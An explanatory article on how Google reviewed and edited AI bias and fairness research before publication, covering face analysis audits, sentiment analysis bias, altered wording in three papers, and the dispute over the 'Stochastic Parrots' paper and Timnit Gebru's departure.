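# Company review of AI fairness and bias research before publication

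## What is company review before publication, and why is research on AI bias subject to it?

In company review before publication, an employer or funder checks a research paper before the authors submit or publish it, and can ask for changes or refuse permission. Technology companies employ many of the people who study bias in artificial intelligence, so some research on unfair software goes through review at a company that sells such software before the public sees it. The practice drew wide attention in 2020. That year Google added an extra round of review for a list of sensitive topics, including bias in its own services, and in December the researcher Timnit Gebru left the company in a dispute over a paper. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

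Company review is separate from peer review, in which a journal or conference sends a submitted paper to outside specialists, who judge whether it is good enough to publish. A paper from a company laboratory normally has to pass company review first, then peer review. The company is the paper's sponsor, meaning a firm that pays for research, whether as employer, contract partner or donor. A sponsor edit is a change authors make to wording or content because the sponsor asked for it.

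Academic freedom allows university scholars to choose their research questions and publish their results without approval from employers or funders. It does not protect company employees, who may publish only as much as company policy allows, and a company can change its policy. In December 2020, the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin revealed Google's tighter review and noted in the same article that the company's public website promised its scientists "substantial" freedom.

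### What a reviewer can do

A company reviewer's powers range from harmless to absolute. Most of the examples below come from Google, because reporters obtained its internal correspondence. The examples show that reviewers have used these powers, but they provide little evidence of how often.

1. Check for trade secrets. Google's standard review did this long before anyone argued about it, according to the employees who spoke to Dave and Dastin.
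2. Correct facts. Someone who works on a product can see that a draft describes an old version of it, or misstates how it works.
3. Change the tone. A senior Google manager told the authors of a paper on content recommendation to "take great care to strike a positive tone".
4. Ask for context. A request to add context asks authors to include further facts, such as later findings or efforts to reduce a harm. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, complained that Gebru's paper dwelt on harms and left out the work under way to address them.
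5. Delete findings. One Google team showed that AI systems can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Its draft explained how this might break copyright or European privacy law. After company review the authors took the legal risks out.
6. Delay. The same paper went through more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers before it appeared.
7. Remove names. A Google executive told Gebru to take her own name and those of several team members off her paper or else retract it, as Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, recounts.
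8. Refuse permission. The paper then does not appear, at least not from the company.

Trade-secret checks and factual corrections do readers little harm, and a correction may well improve the paper. If the company refuses to allow publication, the authors know about it and can protest or resign. Softened sentences and missing paragraphs are harder to deal with because readers can't see these changes in the published paper, and usually have to rely on a leak to learn whether the sponsor shaped it.

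### Face analysis

Google's 2020 rules required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying face analysis, sentiment analysis, or the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Each is a major topic in AI bias research, and each has a history that explains why a company would be nervous about it.

Face analysis software infers an attribute such as gender, age or expression from a picture of a face, whereas face recognition software identifies the person. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the classic test of face analysis. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab and Gebru was then at Microsoft Research, so a Microsoft employee co-wrote a paper that measured the failures of a Microsoft product. They presented it at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, the forerunner of FAccT, which is now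 a main venue for research on AI bias.

The two researchers wanted to know how well commercial software told women's faces from men's, and whether its accuracy depended on skin colour. Existing test sets were little help. In one released by the US government, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. So the researchers built their own set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which they chose for the high share of women in parliament and the range of skin tones. A dermatologist decided each person's place on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step medical classification of skin, and the researchers counted the first three steps as lighter and the last three as darker. In April and May 2017 they tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The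 table shows the share of faces whose gender each service got wrong.

| Service | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Two of the three services were wrong about roughly one in three darker-skinned women, but almost never about lighter-skinned men. Random guessing between the two possible answers would be wrong half the time.

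To check whether the African portraits were just worse photographs, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African pictures alone, which were of good and even quality and included people of both skin groups. The pattern held. Microsoft's service made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru were more cautious about the cause. Face++ was most accurate on darker-skinned men, which is difficult to explain if dark skin alone causes the errors. They suggested that facial shape or styles of dress and hair missing from the training data might also matter.

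These figures are out of date. *Race and Gender*, Gebru's later survey of the field, reports that Microsoft and IBM released new versions within six months of publication. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes current official figures from tests of software that developers submit, but its face-analysis programme covers age estimation and not gender classification, so no official figure directly updates the 2018 table. *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a trade press report by Biometric Update on an earlier May update of the tests, says that average errors and gaps between groups fell among the algorithms that were new at the time. Some gaps remained, and not always in the expected direction. One strong entry in that round had a false negative rate of 0.128 for men and 0.060 for women. Singal (2026) reported in September,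 in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, that which product ranks best still depends partly on whose faces are in the test.

Face recognition looks worse. In 2019 NIST found that most of the algorithms it tested differed in accuracy between demographic groups. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a NIST talk from June, gave the extremes for one algorithm from March 2023. It wrongly matched two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, and two different Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72, more than 200 times as often. These figures come from a single product, more than three years old, and compare the two ends of a long range. But Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that gaps persist in the newest round of the same test. Better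 cameras would fix only some of this. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page attributes many missed matches to poor photography, such as underexposed dark skin, but says that false matches between strangers occur even in excellent pictures and can arise when the training data contain too few people from a group.

### Sentiment analysis

Sentiment analysis is software that scores a text as positive or negative. Companies use it to sort more reviews, complaints and posts than any human team could read. Google opened such a service to outside developers in July 2016. Its scores ranged from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

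In October 2017 Andrew Thompson, a writer for the technology site Motherboard, noticed odd scores while using Google's sentiment analyzer for a project of his own. He began to test it with short sentences about identity and reported the results in *Google's Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017). The analyzer scored "I'm Christian" as positive and "I'm a Sikh" as more positive. It scored "I'm a Jew" as slightly negative, along with statements about being homosexual or being a gay black woman. It scored a statement about being a dog as neutral.

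This probably happens because such software learns from text that people have written, so a word that appears mostly in hostile or unhappy sentences gets a low score. John Giannandrea, then Google's head of AI, had told a conference earlier that year that "if we give these systems biased data, they will be biased". But this explanation does not fit every result. Motherboard cited Princeton research in which another language tool associated black names with unpleasant words, yet Google's service consistently rated personal names as neutral.

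Thompson's spot check is thin evidence, because it used only a few sentences and nobody could compute an error rate from it. Google still apologised, promised to correct the case and said it was working on its models. *Incident 14* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, collects six press reports on the affair. Thompson needed nobody's permission to publish, but a Google scientist who wanted to write up the same test three years later would have had to go through the new review first, because the test looked for bias in a Google service.

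### Why an audit has to sort people into groups

Demographic categorisation means sorting people, sometimes with software, into groups such as race, gender or political affiliation. Simonite reports that Gebru, as a doctoral student at Stanford, helped train a system that identified 22 million cars in Google Street View images of 200 US cities. The mix of cars gave a rough estimate of who lived there. More pickup trucks were associated with more white residents, and more Buicks with more black residents. A company might understandably want a lawyer to read a paper that infers residents' race from images of their streets.

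At other times researchers do the sorting themselves, in order to test software. An audit, meaning a test of a working AI system for errors or unequal treatment, cannot avoid it. The error rate for a group is the number of mistakes on its members divided by the number of members, and without labels there is nothing to divide by. All that remains is the overall rate, which is an average weighted by each group's share of the test set. For Microsoft's service in *Gender Shades*, taking the groups in the order darker women, darker men, lighter women, lighter men:

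0.213 × 20.8% + 0.250 × 6.0% + 0.233 × 1.7% + 0.303 × 0.0% ≈ 6.3%

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the faces but accounted for some 70% of the mistakes, which the overall error rate of 6.3% does not show. The make-up of the test set matters just as much. With the same four error rates, the overall rate on the older government set, where 4.4% of the faces are darker-skinned women, would be about 2.2%, even though the software would be no better. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that a company could use such aggregate results to argue that a product was ready for the market.

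Choosing the labels is difficult. Racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and people within one category can have very different skin, so the two authors used skin type instead. The scale they used is coarse for darker skin and gives three of its six steps to people whom others would see as white. They used two gender classes because the products offered only two, and assigned them based on names, titles and appearance. Gebru later stressed that software that sorts people this way may misgender transgender people or expose them in public. An audit of gender classification thus has to do, on a small scale, some of the same sorting that critics object to in the product.

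Privacy law makes this harder. European data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation as special categories of data, and forbids processing them unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A company that wanted to audit a service across its real users would have to ask them for this information or guess it, and guesses may be wrong or unwelcome. Studying members of parliament avoided much of this difficulty because governments publish their names and portraits, which they don't do for ordinary customers.

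### Why companies treat these papers differently

The only commercial risk in publishing most computer science papers is that a competitor will learn something. A paper on bias can harm a company without revealing any trade secrets, because it shows customers, courts and legislators how a product fails and who is affected. *Gender Shades* named three products that anyone could buy. Gebru lists among its consequences the new versions from Microsoft and IBM and a call from members of Congress, including Kamala Harris and Cory Booker, to regulate police use of face analysis.

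Discrimination law makes bias findings a legal risk for companies. US law forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, and a claimant's lawyer would ask for a table of results by group. Amazon shut down an automated hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", a case Gebru also describes. Regulators read this kind of evidence too, and NIST lists policy makers among the intended readers of its 2019 report on demographic differences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken face matches, as of March 2026. It also reports that federal regulators barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, in part because false matches were more common in stores that served mainly black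 and Asian neighbourhoods.

Google gave much the same reason for its extra review. According to an internal page that Dave and Dastin quoted, "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". This is a fair description of the risk, but it also means that the company deciding whether a paper may appear has a direct interest in its contents. Older industries have long had the same conflict of interest, and Simonite points out that independent experts in chemicals and mining are sceptical of company-funded researchers who study toxicity or pollution. Company researchers, however, are central to the study of AI's harms.

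## How did Google's review of sensitive topics work?

Google's scientists needed the company's permission to publish long before it drew up a list of sensitive topics. Google Walkout for Real Change, the employee group behind a worldwide staff protest in 2018, revealed the approval system's name, PubApprove, in a December 2020 open letter about Timnit Gebru's departure, as VentureBeat (2020) reported. The rules of June 2020 added a second check to this system for certain subjects only.

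### PubApprove

Jeff Dean described the official rules in an email to research staff that December. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed a leaked copy, and Dean later posted the email himself. Employees had to get every paper reviewed before submitting it outside Google, and they had to allow two weeks for the review. Reviewers often asked for changes, and they judged some papers unsuitable. Dean wrote that a "cross functional team" had read Gebru's paper as part of the regular process, which suggests that people other than researchers took part.

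Authors also sought support from their colleagues and managers. According to the staff letter, a subject specialist and Gebru's manager had approved her paper, and nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it, before it entered PubApprove.

Executives and researchers disagreed about what the system was for. Dean said that Google aimed to "rival peer-reviewed journals" in the rigour of its reviews. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, answered on Twitter that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures, but "never for the quality of the literature review". MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported the exchange and added that William Fitzgerald, a former Google public relations manager, also doubted Dean's account. Eight current and former employees told Dave and Dastin that the standard review looked for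 pitfalls such as leaked trade secrets, which is closer to Le Roux's description.

The speed of the process fits this narrower purpose. According to figures from internal records in the staff letter, which Vice reported, most approvals came right before a conference's deadline and 41% came after it. These figures need some caution because they come from employees who were protesting against the company. Approval can come after the deadline because conferences take weeks or months to choose papers and then let authors hand in a corrected final version. Gebru's paper was submitted for review on 7 October 2020 and approved a day later. A reviewer with one day can look for an unreleased product or a confidential number, but can hardly check the paper's 128 references.

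Google also had many papers to review. According to its *Publications* page, the company publishes hundreds a year and encourages its staff to publish. A quick check for secrets is practical at that volume. But if authors routinely broke the two-week rule, managers could ignore this for most papers and enforce the rule against one they disliked. Dean cited the short notice when he explained why Google had blocked Gebru's paper on large language models.

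### Early trouble over fairness papers

Google was giving papers on fairness more than the standard review as early as 2016, when it published its first research paper on fairness in machine learning, the technique by which software learns from examples. Simonite says the paper was about how to make prediction systems, such as one that estimates whether a borrower will default, treat people equally regardless of gender, race or religion. Internal deliberations delayed the paper for months. Managers were unsure whether Google should publicly discuss discrimination by software, which seemed to them a more complex and sensitive subject than its labs' usual research.

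Simonite's description doesn't suggest that the paper criticised a Google product; its subject was enough to delay it. After the paper was published, however, Google promoted it in a blog post for general readers and joined Microsoft as a sponsor of the main workshop on fairness in machine learning. Google apparently wanted to be known for its work in this field but was nervous about how to achieve that.

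Margaret Mitchell joined Google from Microsoft a couple of weeks after that paper appeared. Her first publication there was about making smile-detection software work well for people of different races and genders. She chose smiles partly because people associate them with pleasant things, but she still went through rounds of meetings with lawyers over how the paper should discuss gender and race. According to Simonite, more conventional AI projects did not seem to meet the same hesitancy.

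The friction varied within the company. In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced Model Cards, short documents that record where an algorithm works well and where it is likely to fail. Google's cloud computing division adopted them to show the public how its face detection software performed on different kinds of images. So one part of the company was willing to publish some of a product's weaknesses, at least in documents that its own staff filled in.

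Gebru remembered other papers differently. In a December 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review (2020), she said that people at Google had earlier "watered down the research results a lot" after public relations and policy staff objected to certain wording or details. She gave no titles or dates, so outsiders cannot compare the drafts with the published versions. Her account suggests that public relations staff influenced some papers before any written rule required their involvement, though she joined only in September 2018 and some of these cases may date from after June 2020.

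A Google employee with experience of research review also told Simonite that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, the company's oldest and most powerful businesses. Other researchers there told him that AI papers quite often made the company nervous before release, but that authors could usually work through their managers' objections. These recollections from unnamed staff describe an informal system in which the outcome depended on the manager and the product.

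### The rules of June 2020

The sensitive-topics review turned some of this habit into a rule. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff at the start of a project, when they might have only an idea, whereas PubApprove dealt with finished papers. This earlier timing can make the review's effects harder to document, because if a researcher drops a study after talking with a lawyer, there is no draft for a reporter to find.

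Dave and Dastin published part of a list that ran to dozens of subjects. Besides face analysis, sentiment analysis, demographic categorisation and bias in Google's own services, it included:

- systems that recommend or personalise web content
- China, Iran and Israel
- the oil industry, insurance, telecoms, home security and self-driving vehicles
- COVID-19, religion and location data

Any large company would be nervous about some of these subjects. Others are close to Alphabet's own businesses. Google sells home security cameras, its sister company Waymo runs self-driving taxis, and YouTube depends on recommendations. The list covered a very wide range of research on bias. An audit for racial bias would seem to need the consultation even if it tested another company's product, and an audit of a Google service fell under two of the listed topics.

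The rule required consultation, and Dave and Dastin did not report an outright ban on any subject. On its internal page, Google attributed the new risks to advances in technology and "the growing complexity of our external environment". Governments were proposing rules for AI at the time, and some officials had cited studies of bias in face analysis.

The list and the explanation come from internal Google web pages. Dave and Dastin could not date the page containing the explanation, but three current employees told them that the policy began in June. Google declined to comment, but Dean discussed the review with staff the following February, so its existence is not in dispute.

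Less is known about how the consultation went in practice. In one account, Gebru wrote to colleagues that she had told the public relations and policy staff about her language-model paper before she began writing it, and that in two months they had sent her only requests for updates. Dave and Dastin could not determine whether that paper went through the sensitive-topics review.

Four staff researchers, including Mitchell, told the two reporters that Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm. Mitchell saw "a serious problem of censorship" if qualified scientists could not publish appropriate work for reasons unrelated to good peer review. Dean responded that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year, among more than 1,000 projects in total. He conceded that too many checks "can become cumbersome" and said that the company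 was improving the process.

### Three papers and what reviewers changed

Dave and Dastin found that, for at least three papers, Google had asked the authors not to show its technology in a bad light. Two months later, Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* reported the exact words that company lawyers had changed in one of these papers. The table shows the known wording before and after company review, with sources.

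| Paper | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems, 2020 | "concerns" about "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results", "insufficient diversity of content" and "political polarization"; a mention of YouTube | "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content"; no references to Google products | A draft that Dave and Dastin saw, and correspondence that someone read to them |
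| Understanding a foreign language, December 2020 | A harsher reference to mistakes by Google Translate (exact words unknown) | The authors used Google Translate; in a separate sentence, they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations" | One unnamed person |
| Extracting training data, December 2020 | "concerns"; "dangers"; the words "breach" and "sensitive"; possible violations of copyright and privacy law; a finding about copyrighted text; references to Google technology | "considerations"; "risks"; the other items deleted | An unnamed person, and an internal email that Reuters saw |

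The new review may not have produced all these changes. According to Dave and Dastin, officials stepped in at a late stage in the recommender case, and recommender systems were on the list. Translation was not on the part of the list they published.

The recommender paper is the best documented of the three, because later versions are public. A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products each user sees. A senior manager reviewed the paper shortly before publication in the summer of 2020 and told its authors to "strike a positive tone", adding, "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges". A researcher then told the reviewers that the authors had "updated to remove all references to Google products".

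A July 2021 version of *What are you optimizing for?* suggests how these instructions changed the text. In it, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) write that earlier researchers had argued for adding new objectives to recommender systems, including accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, as well as less addiction and polarisation. The positive phrase in the table is therefore part of a list of things people want from the software. Readers can infer that somebody must have seen a problem with accuracy or fairness, but the sentence doesn't say that recommender systems cause one. The 2020 text may have differed in other respects.

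The manager's caveat held up, because real criticisms remained in the published paper. Stray and colleagues call current practice "fundamentally reactive", since companies tend to deal with problems one at a time and often after they have spread. They warn that a company that switches from rewarding clicks to rewarding time spent in an app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They also discuss a model for detecting toxic comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, and say that such software can misread comments in ways biased by race and gender.

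The missing product names are more noticeable. The paper's main purpose is to describe how large commercial recommender systems have changed in response to human values, and it discusses Facebook, Twitter and Spotify by name. The main text never mentions YouTube, although the first draft did and two of the authors were well placed to know about it. A reader in 2021 could easily have concluded that these were mainly other companies' problems.

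Those two authors are Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon. In 2020 Dave and Dastin noticed that the published paper did not credit the Google researchers who had worked on it, and could not find out why. A footnote to both names in the 2021 version says that earlier versions had withheld them "by determination of their employer". The footnote does not name the employer, but together with the earlier report it indicates that it was Google. The authors themselves have made public no other evidence about the three edits. Without the two names, readers of the first version could not know that YouTube's owner had employees among the authors and a chance to edit the paper.

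The evidence for the translation case is thinner. One unnamed person told Dave and Dastin that a paper's authors had softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes at the request of company reviewers. The softened text mentions the tool in one sentence and inaccurate translations in another, and leaves readers to connect the two. Without the draft, we can't tell how much readers lost. The reporters did not name the paper. *ParsiNLU* (Khashabi, Cohan and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests of how well software understands Persian, may be the paper. It appeared in the same month, three of its authors worked at Google, and they made some use of machine translation. This is a guess based on the date and subject, and other papers may also fit.

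### The paper on extracting training data

The third paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), is the one from which authors removed a discussion of legal risks after more than 100 emails with reviewers. It showed that an outsider can recover pieces of a language model's training text just by sending the model queries. This is a privacy problem because the text may contain names, addresses or telephone numbers. If a hospital trained a model on patient records and released it, an attacker might recover some of the records.

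The researchers tested GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had trained on text from the public internet. They had it generate text with no meaningful input, picked out passages it might have memorised, and searched for each one on the internet by hand. Carlini (2025) recalls in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* that they could check only about 1,800 candidates, and that some 600 were real training data, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. The 600 is a minimum, because the team stopped looking once it had made its point. The team also found that larger models were more vulnerable, which was awkward for a company that was building larger models.

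GPT-2 was not a Google product, and only four of the paper's twelve authors worked at Google. The others were at Stanford, Berkeley, Northeastern, Harvard, OpenAI and Apple. Google's review therefore changed a paper written mostly by people who did not work there. Company review often has this effect when laboratories collaborate, because one author's employer can delay the text for everyone.

On 8 February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, one of the four, sent hundreds of colleagues an email of about 1,200 words about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. He said the lawyers required the edits, and he called the word changes "negative-to-neutral" swaps. If scientists write that they find something worrying and a lawyer makes them change it to sound nicer, he wrote, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in". Reuters saw the email, and Carlini did not answer its requests for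 comment.

Google disputed this. It told Reuters that its lawyers had not tried to control the paper's tone and that it had no objection to the topics. It said the lawyers had edited the paper thoroughly because they found some legal terms used inaccurately. This is plausible for some of the changes, since "breach" and "sensitive" have particular meanings in privacy law and computer scientists may well use them loosely. It is harder to see what legal error the lawyers corrected by changing "dangers" to "risks". The draft is not public, so readers cannot fully check either side's description of the edits against it.

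The most serious item on Carlini's list is the loss of the finding about copyright. A paragraph on whether memorised text breaks the law is an opinion by people without legal training, but the researchers had observed a model reproducing copyrighted text. The paper was still about privacy, and Carlini wrote in 2025 that his team had been looking for personal data, not novels or paintings. By then, however, lawyers on both sides of copyright cases against AI companies were citing his papers. Google's legal department had good reason to expect that someone would one day quote such sentences in court.

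In the paper's current abstract, Carlini and colleagues use at least one word of the disputed kind, writing that, "worryingly", larger models are more vulnerable. Either the lawyers allowed the word or the authors restored it in a later version.

### The changes Google promised in 2021

Eleven days after Carlini's email, Google fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Research executives addressed staff at a meeting around the same time. Reuters heard an hour-long recording of the meeting, and two people confirmed its contents. Google declined to comment.

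Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said that some teams were already trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and help scientists navigate the reviews. She said that Google would introduce it everywhere by the end of June 2021 and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean said that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and that he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who had joined Google from Uber the previous September, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told the meeting that Google had to become comfortable with the discomfort of research that criticised the company.

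These promises dealt with confusion and delay. In the reported remarks, nobody said that Google would limit what reviewers could ask for, stop lawyers from changing "concerns" to "considerations", or tell authors who had objected to their work. With a questionnaire, a paper on faster chips could avoid an unnecessary meeting, but a paper on bias in Google's services could still go to the legal department.

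Other announcements from the same weeks suggest that this was the intention. Google put ten teams that worked on subjects such as racial bias in algorithms under one executive, Marian Croak. Dean told researchers to expect firmer guidance on the company's research goals and priorities. A Google source later told Simonite this meant that future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from in-house lawyers, product teams and other experts. This was compatible with Google's plan to review most papers less.

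It is unclear whether Google kept to its timetable. Simonite's article came out on 8 June, three weeks before the deadline, and there seems to be no public account of the finished questionnaire or Ghahramani's clarified rules. Both may well exist unpublished, since a company has little reason to release its internal forms. The evidence about what happened later comes from a researcher who left Google.

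That researcher, Carlini, stayed at Google for four more years, during which its Brain laboratory merged into Google DeepMind, whose later publication rules are a separate matter. He moved to Anthropic in March 2025 and explained why in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025). He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably more difficult over several years, and that he had managed to publish only because he was willing to force his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". He blamed the leadership of Google DeepMind and praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

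He also wrote that scientific papers should do without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief", which is close to what he had told his colleagues in 2021. His account covers research on security and privacy, and he kept the details of his complaints inside the company. It describes one man's experience after some of the management had changed, but it conflicts with the promise that review would be easier for most papers.

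## What happened when Google ordered a paper on large language models withdrawn?

In September 2020, about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, programs that learn to predict words from enormous amounts of text. Google already used its own model, BERT, to help interpret search queries. According to Simonite, two of the company's responsible-AI teams took part, but the Ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, was not invited.

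That month Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything about the ethics of these models. Bender had not, but she suggested writing a paper together. According to CNN's *How one employee’s exit shook Google and the AI industry*, Bender sent an outline within two days, and the authors submitted the paper to FAccT about a month later. Bender had brought in a graduate student and Gebru had added Mitchell and three other Google researchers, so five of the seven authors worked at the company.

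### What the paper argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models had grown too big. They surveyed earlier research and ran no new experiments. BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and its makers trained it on 16 gigabytes of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had about 500 times as many parameters and 36 times as much training text.

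One objection in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was the amount of energy and money needed to train large models. The authors cited an estimate that training a single model, including an automatic search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. A single training run of a basic BERT model took only about as much energy as a flight across the United States, so energy use depends heavily on the method. The authors argued that wealthy users get most of the benefits while poorer countries suffer most from climate change.

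Bender and colleagues argued that even a huge collection of web pages can be unrepresentative, because some people write far more of the web than others. The makers of GPT-2 collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men. Filtering can make this worse. The builders of one large collection threw out any page with a word from a list of about 400, mostly to do with sex, which removes pornography but also much that gay and transgender people write about themselves. Bender and colleagues also doubted that audits could find all the resulting bias, because auditors often measure it with sentiment analysis and similar software that has biases of its own. They wanted developers to collect only as much text as they had the budget to document.

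The authors also thought that researchers were putting too much effort into beating language tests with ever larger models. They warned that people would mistake fluent text for meaningful text. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. As an example, they described a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them".

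Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring, and an academic who saw the submitted version called it "middle of the road". The paper mentions BERT more than a dozen times, but it mentions GPT-3 just as often.

### Approval, and the order to withdraw

Senior people at Google knew about the paper while the authors were writing it. In October Jeff Dean wrote in Gebru's annual review that she should help other teams make language software consistent with Google's AI principles. She replied that she was drafting a paper on the subject with Bender, and he answered that he "would definitely learn from reading it". Gebru also told the communications department and Marian Croak, who sat on an internal review panel, about the paper. Croak asked for a copy, but Gebru never got the chance to send one. Gebru did not hide the project, though possibly none of these people read the paper before it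 went to the conference.

The authors also sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she wanted the readers to include people who build large language models, people who use them, people who work on their biases, and people who might disagree with the authors. Bender told CNN that they had asked so many researchers because the work was "likely to ruffle some feathers".

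Gebru submitted the paper to PubApprove on 7 October, and Google approved it on 8 October. VentureBeat, summarising the staff letter, dates her manager's earlier approval to September. The authors had only begun the paper that month, so the manager may have approved an outline, or the date may be a mistake.

Six weeks later, on Thursday 19 November, a meeting appeared in Gebru's calendar at about two in the afternoon, scheduled for half past four. At the meeting, Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of engineering at Google Research, told her to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. By Gebru's account, Kacholia said that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable.

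Gebru asked what was wrong with the paper. Kacholia gave Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, a list of its supposed flaws and told him to read it to her but not to send it. Bengio read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. The critics remained anonymous. According to Gebru's memory and her notes from the time, they proposed no specific changes. They objected that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too gloomy about the technology. They also said that all Google's uses of language models were "engineered to avoid" the problems in question. In an email that Platformer published, Gebru called the document "privileged and confidential". American companies often use "privileged" for communications with their lawyers, so lawyers may have been involved, but this is only an inference. Google later told Simonite that managers had held back partly because they feared Gebru would spread their feedback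 around the company.

She spent the holiday writing a six-page reply, *Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google*. In it, she answered the criticisms as best she could and asked how to revise the paper. She sent the reply the next day, writing that she hoped for conversation "rather than just further orders". On Monday Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

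On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first she offered Kacholia to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. If Google refused, she would leave after taking time to prepare her team. The second went to a mailing list for women in Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory. In it she accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because such documents made no difference.

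Kacholia replied the following day that Google would not meet the conditions and that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of the email to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru was on holiday and first heard the news from a member of her team.

FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper, and the authors presented it in March 2021. It lists only four authors. Gebru gave her affiliation as Black in AI, a group she had co-founded, and Mitchell appeared as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". In the acknowledgements, Bender and colleagues say that the paper had seven authors and that an employer had made some of them remove their names. They thank the other three, Ben Hutchinson, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, only for their comments. Bender (2021) named all seven in *On the dangers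 of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a talk that September.

Google got several authors' names removed from the paper but could not stop its publication, because it had no authority over Bender, a tenured professor, or her student. If all seven authors had worked at Google, the paper might never have appeared.

### The two accounts

Dean gave the company's version of events in his email to research staff on 3 December. Gebru's colleagues responded in their open letter four days later, and she gave more details in interviews.

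| Point in dispute | Dean | Gebru and her colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Google requires two weeks, and the authors gave one day | Two weeks was not a requirement, and fast or late approval was common |
| Approval | It came before the reviewers had responded | It was valid, and managers overrode it weeks later |
| Quality | The paper ignored too much relevant research | It had 128 references, and some 30 researchers had received a draft |
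| Feedback | The authors learned why the paper fell short | They got nothing in writing and no chance to revise |
| Departure | Gebru resigned | Google fired her |

Dean wrote in his email that the paper "was approved for submission and submitted", so the dispute is about whether that approval should have counted. CNN reports that Gebru's team analysed 140 recent papers and found that Google had approved most of them within a day. The staff letter's figure of 41% approved after the deadline is consistent with this finding. If these figures are right, managers seldom enforced the two-week rule, and late notice alone can't explain why they blocked this paper.

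Despite these numbers, the rule may have existed, and Google may have had a reason to enforce it here. A manager might reasonably let a late paper on speech recognition through and stop a late one about problems with the company's search technology. Neither side has published a comparison of this paper with other late papers on awkward subjects, which would be needed to test for unequal treatment.

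The 30 readers are good evidence that the authors looked for criticism, but weaker evidence of the paper's quality, since people who receive a draft may not approve of it. Gebru said in December that she and her co-authors still had a document full of the readers' feedback to work through. The published paper thanks 26 people by name, including Bengio and Emma Strubell, whose energy estimates the authors used.

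Both accounts of the feedback may describe the same event, because Bengio did read out reasons. But the authors' colleagues pointed out that the final version was not due for more than a month, which left time to add missing research. Gebru had also asked in writing what to change. Dean did not explain in his email why Google wanted the paper withdrawn instead of corrected.

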